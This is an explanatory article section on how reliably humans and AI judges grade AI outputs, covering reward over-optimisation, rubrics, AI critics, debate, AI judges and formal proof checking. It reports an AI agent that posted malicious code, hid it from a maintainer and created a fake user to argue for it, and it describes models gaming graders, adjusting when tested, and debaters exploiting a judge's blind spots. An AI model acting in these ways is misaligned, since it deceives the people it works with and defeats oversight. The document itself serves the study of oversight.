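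AI assistants may learn flattery from the people who judge their answers. According to earlier research that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review, people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views, and assistants trained on those preferences tend to tell users what they want to hear.

### Searching for what judges overrate

So far, the answers were fixed and only their probabilities changed. But a language model can also produce outputs that no judge has seen. The harder developers train it to earn high rewards, the more likely it is to produce outputs that the reward model scores wrongly, which researchers call over-optimisation.

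Suppose ordinary outputs vary in quality around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. But one output in 1,000 contains a convincing fabrication. Such an output has a real quality of −2, but the reward model scores it 8. This reward model would still pick the better output in about 99.8% of random pairs. The table shows the average result when a developer generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward.

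| Outputs to choose from | Reward of the chosen output | Its real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | −2.0 |

As optimisation continues, the reward keeps rising, while quality first improves and then collapses. A developer who watched only the reward would have no reason to stop. A reward model's high accuracy on a test set does little to prevent this, because the test set contains almost none of the outputs that strong optimisation would find. The experiments with reversed labels mostly measured test-set accuracy, so they can't show that a reward model trained on noisy labels is safe to optimise against.

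Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI found the same rise and fall in 2022. They let a large reward model play the part of the human judge, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised against the smaller ones. When they picked the best of many outputs, the large model's score followed a curve of the form

$$d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the optimisation has moved from the original model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and then falls. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality dropped. The stand-in judge had one fixed standard, so disagreement between people played no part. Over-optimisation only needs an imperfect reward model, and inconsistent or biased judges make reward models less perfect.

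Human evaluators can also be a source of error. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained small language models with human feedback methods, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. Training made the answers more convincing but not more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18 points for programming tasks.

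Such a change can look like progress. Suppose that half of a system's answers are correct, before and after training, and that judges always accept 90% of the correct ones. If the share of wrong answers they accept rises by 24 points, from 40% to 64%, the system's apparent success rate goes from 65% to 77%. A developer who corrected for the judges' old error rate would still be misled, because the training changed it. (Wen's participants had far less time than GDPval's graders, and more time might have exposed some of the errors.)

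### Christiano's warning

In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, included this problem in a much larger warning. He spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if developers move as fast as they can, but hopes they are lower because governments may intervene.

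*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the lectures' host, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, regard training from human feedback as a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people. Models are now learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The agent hid what it had done from the project's maintainer and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable.

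The incident shows an AI system working to change a person's verdict, which is a more serious problem than a reward model that happens to overrate some outputs. It doesn't show that inconsistent raters taught the agent to deceive. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano also said that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. If so, all the calculations above are too optimistic, because they treat a judge's error rate as fixed, while a system that can predict what its judge tends to miss can raise that rate for its own work.

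Little of the criticism of the lectures concerned grading. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, objects that Christiano undermines his own position by sitting on the board of a company whose products he fears. Even if this complaint about his conduct were fair, it would not refute the argument about grading.

In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, an interview published a few days after the lectures, Patel summarises Christiano's view that better graders, and fixes for the tricks models use to score well without doing the task, will be useful for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling systems far more capable than people.

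## Can tools and AI assistance make human judgment more reliable?

Developers who want better grading can give human graders clearer forms, critiques from an AI, or a debate between two AI systems. They can also let an AI judge or an automated check decide instead. Most of these methods make verdicts more consistent, but fewer have been shown to make them more accurate.

### Rubrics

A rubric splits a verdict into smaller checks, often yes-or-no questions, and sets the weight of each. It mainly targets stable pattern noise. Two accountants who care about different things in a spreadsheet will score it more alike if the rubric gives five points for the calculations and one for the layout. A rubric can also remind a judge of a check she would have forgotten, but it can't give her the knowledge to carry it out.

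Experts who use a rubric can agree very closely. Two university writing tutors who scored essays for *iRULER* (2026), a tool for building rubrics, reached an alpha of 0.96 on the total score. An AI judge's scores also matched the tutors' better with the rubric (a weighted kappa of 0.88) than without it (0.76). But sharing a rubric will make the AI and the tutors agree more, even if the rubric doesn't measure good writing.

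Simpler scales raise agreement partly by discarding detail. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes two people who judged whether an AI model had corrected its own answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68 for a yes-or-no verdict and 0.45 on a five-level scale (the paper gives 0.54 in another passage). The yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish an answer that stayed wrong from one that got worse.

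Splitting a verdict into separate criteria can also show where the disagreement is. In *Autorubric* (2026), two sets of labels for the same 50 items had a kappa of 0.87 for naturalness but 0.62 for factual accuracy. The disagreements about accuracy were typically over whether leaving something out counts as a factual gap, and adding a sentence to the rubric could settle that question.

A rubric's omissions matter more when everyone follows it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of AI answers, choosing many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers. AI judges using rubrics they had written themselves picked the better answer only about 58% of the time. With the experts' rubrics, accuracy was 27 percentage points higher. The models were good at checking explicit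 instructions but tended to miss what a question implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks, even if the question doesn't mention them. The gap might be smaller on ordinary pairs, where appearance is less misleading. Good rubrics also take a lot of work. Each of these required two annotators and a senior reviewer.

A clearer rubric can raise agreement between judges without raising accuracy. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) identified the parts of a rubric that five AI judges disagreed about most and had another AI model rewrite them. On news summaries, agreement between the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, from 0.577, but their agreement with experts didn't measurably change (the rank correlation fell by 0.007). When Han and Kim rewrote the same number of less disputed clauses instead, the judges ended up slightly closer to the experts, though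 this could be chance. The AI judges had apparently settled on a common reading of the rubric that was no closer to the experts' reading.

Splitting a judgment into finer parts doesn't necessarily help either. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using AI models as graders, with expert grades as the standard. One plain rubric in a single prompt usually matched the expert grades best. The table shows the average error as a share of the scoring scale, across five AI models.

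| What the AI models graded | One plain rubric | Rubric split into weighted sub-criteria |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 12% to 14% | 14% to 18% |
| Answers to harmful requests | 10% to 15% | 20% to 39% |

The report's headline figure, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error, comes from comparing the plain rubric with weaker AI graders, not with the split rubric. Splitting the rubric may also have done badly for a reason specific to this test, since the researchers tuned the weights on AI-written examples that may not have resembled the real ones.

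On biology questions with long lists of required points, asking about one point at a time cut the error of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 26% to 16%. GPT-4.1's error rose from 12% to 14%, which could be chance. A tired person with a list of 22 points may be more like the small model, but RAND didn't test that. Its only human comparison was a pilot in which three non-experts on each of two tasks used the plain rubric. They were no more accurate than GPT-4.1.

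### AI critics

The UK's AI Security Institute describes the purpose of AI assistance as reducing hard problems to easier ones for which we can rely on human judgment. In the simplest version, a model lists possible flaws in a piece of work and a person decides which are real. This is meant to catch errors caused by missing knowledge or lapses of attention. A doctor may not notice that a treatment plan ignores a patient's kidney disease, but she can quickly confirm the problem once someone points it out.

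Early experiments at OpenAI were encouraging. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that people who saw AI-written critiques of summaries noticed about 50% more flaws. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also invented some. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones, so they helped mainly by removing false reports.

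AI critics have since been applied to research. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), four authors rated critiques of experiment designs from 0 to 3 for importance and validity. Their system's critiques averaged 2.44 and human critiques 1.53. The ratings don't measure whether reading the critiques led people to better verdicts, and the raters had helped create the system.

A critic is only useful if the person using it can tell its good objections from its bad ones. *EduPanel* (2026) tested a related skill by planting errors in some of an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos and asking experts to check the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

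Whether that false alarm rate is tolerable depends on how common errors are. If 20 of 100 assessments are wrong, experts with these rates will catch about 9 of them and raise 8 false alarms. If only 5 are wrong, they will catch about 2 and raise 9 or 10 false alarms, so fewer than one in five of their objections will be justified. An AI critic with the same rates would have the same problem, and people who see mostly false alarms may stop checking its objections.

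The experts also rarely acted on what they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI judge was wrong and 17% when it was right. Counting only the errors people notice will therefore exaggerate how much their judgments improve.

AI critiques can also make people agree for the wrong reason. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) warns that a detailed AI critique covers a lot of evidence but influences which issues human supervisors focus on. If three reviewers read the same critique, they may all check the five flaws it lists and miss a sixth that it omits. Having them record a verdict before reading the critique would at least show how much it changed their judgments.

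### Debate

A critic can be wrong or dishonest, so it makes sense to let another model answer it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it debate. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's weakest claim, so the judge doesn't need to check everything. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

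The best-known results on debate come from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate made judges much more accurate at answering questions about stories, but the debaters could quote from the stories, which the judges could not read themselves. Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested debate without a hidden text, where it did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

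Later experiments tested claims that people may already have opinions about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used little-known scientific and technological developments and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

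| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, 2024 | People | 60% | 88% |
| Hidden stories, 2024 | AI models | 48% | 76% |
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | People | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Science and technology, 2026 | People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

In both later experiments, a single AI adviser that argued for one answer didn't help. Accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% for the COVID-19 claims and from 51.3% to 48.8% for the science questions.

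The 2026 result is weaker than a gain of 16 points suggests. The judges, who appear from the percentages to have numbered 92, started below the 50% expected from guessing, so ignoring the debate and flipping coins would have raised their score to about 50%. Their final 57.6% is close enough to 50% that chance could explain the difference, and it is not clearly higher than the 48.8% scored by people who heard a single adviser.

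Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Developers who want to use weaker AI models to judge stronger ones can't assume that debate will help the weaker models as much as it might help people.

Debaters could also try to resolve their disagreement instead of trying to win. In Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two AI advisers look for the exact point on which they differ, and either may switch to the other's answer. The researchers used 620 difficult questions on which the advisers initially disagreed and one of them was right. The judges, two small AI models, got only 19.6% right on their own.

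| Help the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both advisers | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did no better here than picking one of the two advisers' answers at random, which would have been right half the time. Collaboration did better, but the judge contributed almost nothing. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 reported cases. Most of the remaining errors must therefore come from advisers agreeing on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. A judge who knew which adviser was generally better, and always trusted that one, would have been right 64.6% of the time. Collaboration also assumes that the advisers are honest, whereas debate is supposed to work even when one of them is not.

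### Why debate can survive carelessness but not a blind spot

Suppose an AI system presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Its opponent challenges that step, and a person judges only that step. She gets 2% of such judgments wrong.

If a judge errs at random on 2% of steps, a dishonest debater can't predict her errors. Wherever it puts the false step, it wins only 2% of the time, so honesty earns more reward in training. Asking several people to judge independently would reduce the error further. But suppose she is always wrong about the same 20 of 1,000 steps and right about the rest. Her error rate is still 2%, but a debater that knows which steps she gets wrong can put the false step there and win every time.

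The debater doesn't need to understand the judge's psychology to do this, since training rewards whatever wins. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters learned to exploit an AI judge even as its accuracy on mathematics rose. They also cite one in which training with debate reduced such exploitation, compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's verdicts. Human judges' existing beliefs are one likely source of predictable errors (see *Confirmation bias*).

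Researchers at UK AISI treat systematic human error as one of debate's main weaknesses. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving, who now works there, starts from an ideal procedure that would put a huge number of small questions to people. Asking them all would be impractical, so debate is used to pick out the ones that matter. Designers can try to reduce systematic error by changing the ideal procedure, which Irving presents as a partial remedy. For example, they could add counterarguments, consult people at different points or train the judges differently.

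Using several judges with different weaknesses might also help, because an argument that exploits one person's mistaken belief may fail with another. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of a weighted vote among several people rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate, the best result they got with human judges.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, also from UK AISI, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues examine the same problem in plans to have AI agents do safety research. Much of that research has no clear standard of success, and they argue that people make systematic errors when judging it. The agents could therefore produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, even if none of them intended to deceive anyone. In the longer version of their argument, they add that debate may not fix this because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend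 on each other. For example, five experiments that rely on the same faulty test can look like five separate reasons to believe a system is safe.

### AI judges

Replacing the person with an AI judge removes much of the variation in judgments. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested 15 AI judges on pairs of answers. Seven were language models, and eight were typed decision models, a newer kind of model that returns a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text.

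Order effects have almost disappeared from the newest language models. Swapping the two answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, beyond the share that changed when researchers repeated the question without swapping them. For the five language models from 2026, it changed at most 6%. But all eight decision models had a position bias, of up to 24%, even though they were instructed to ignore the order. The usual fix is to run every pair in both orders, which doubles the cost.

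The models that repeated their verdicts most often were not the most accurate. Six of the decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on a set of ordinary user questions, but picked the answer labelled as better only 65% to 75% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated fewer verdicts (96.4%) but matched the labels more often (80%). Some of the labels may be wrong, but that would affect all the judges.

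The judges also shared weaknesses. Some prompts made verdicts flip much more often than others, and they were nearly the same prompts for decision models and for the 2026 language models (a correlation of 0.95). When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The better answer had been better only in clarity and coherence, and the rewriting may have damaged both, so the models may have been right to reject some of the rewritten answers. A panel of such judges would still share the weakness, as Kohli's nine models did.

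How far a cheap AI judge can replace a better one depends on the task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that the decision model Jev came within three points of GPT-6 when the text itself contained enough to reach a verdict. It fell 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic, where a judge has to work out the answer. Jev was usually less confident on the cases it got wrong, so the researchers accepted its confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, this combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

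A developer could send the uncertain cases to people in the same way, but only if the AI judge is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Li and colleagues tested language models and decision models on long passages of prose with no reference text to check against, and every model was confident even though its accuracy was close to chance.

An AI judge may also detect a defect but have no place to record it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations, and the automated system caught two of them. In an overlapping set of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the automated gate flagged nothing.

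These figures understate what the AI judge detected, because the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, not to the judge's quality scores. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, of which 114 concerned the customer's cart or order confirmation. It filed 113 of those under "brand voice", because its rubric covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. It also used "brand voice" for a conversation in which a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people eventually found belonged to categories missing from the rubric, including safety. Adding the categories and connecting the scores to the gate would fix part of this, but someone would still have to sort the real defects from the false alarms, because the judge suspected a bug in more than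 half of all conversations.

### Tests, outcomes and machine-checked proof

Some work can be checked without a judge. A developer can run a program's tests, or check whether an ordering agent put the right drinks in the database. Zhang, Wang and Lei point out that such a check avoids the judge's blind spots but can't show where a conversation went wrong. Tests also cover only what someone thought to test, and outcomes may take years to appear.

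Mathematics allows the strictest check of this kind. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could referee that much text by reading it, and two human committees that tried might well have disagreed.

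The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. According to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), the certification is based on four questions to ask of AI-generated proofs, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier.

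Experts in Lean and number theory had checked that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, and the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records 175,187 modules without an error. Two independent tools compared the statement the code proves with the one the experts had checked and found an exact match. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step of the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

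The last three questions need almost no expert judgment, and repeating the checks gives the same answers. Using several checkers also makes a shared error much less likely. The first question still needs people, because a computer can't check whether a statement matches what its authors had in mind. In ordinary notation, the Riemann hypothesis says that for every complex number $s$ other than the negative even integers,

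$$\zeta(s) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function and $\mathrm{Re}(s)$ is the real part of $s$. If someone had written "real number" instead of "complex number", the statement would be true and easy to prove, because the zeta function has no other real zeros. Every checker would accept the proof, and it would say nothing about the Riemann hypothesis.

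The people who checked the statement had two advantages over most judges of AI work. The statement is short, so many experts could examine all of it. It is also older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge couldn't have adjusted the wording to suit his proof. *RubricBench* took a similar precaution by having experts write each rubric before they saw the answers.

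The check also leaves some judgments to people. KIberblick noted that nobody yet understood the proof when it was certified, so mathematicians still had to work out which of its ideas were new and useful elsewhere. And most work has no formal statement to check against. A developer writing one for a chatbot's replies to people in distress would first have to settle what the three psychiatrists disagreed about.
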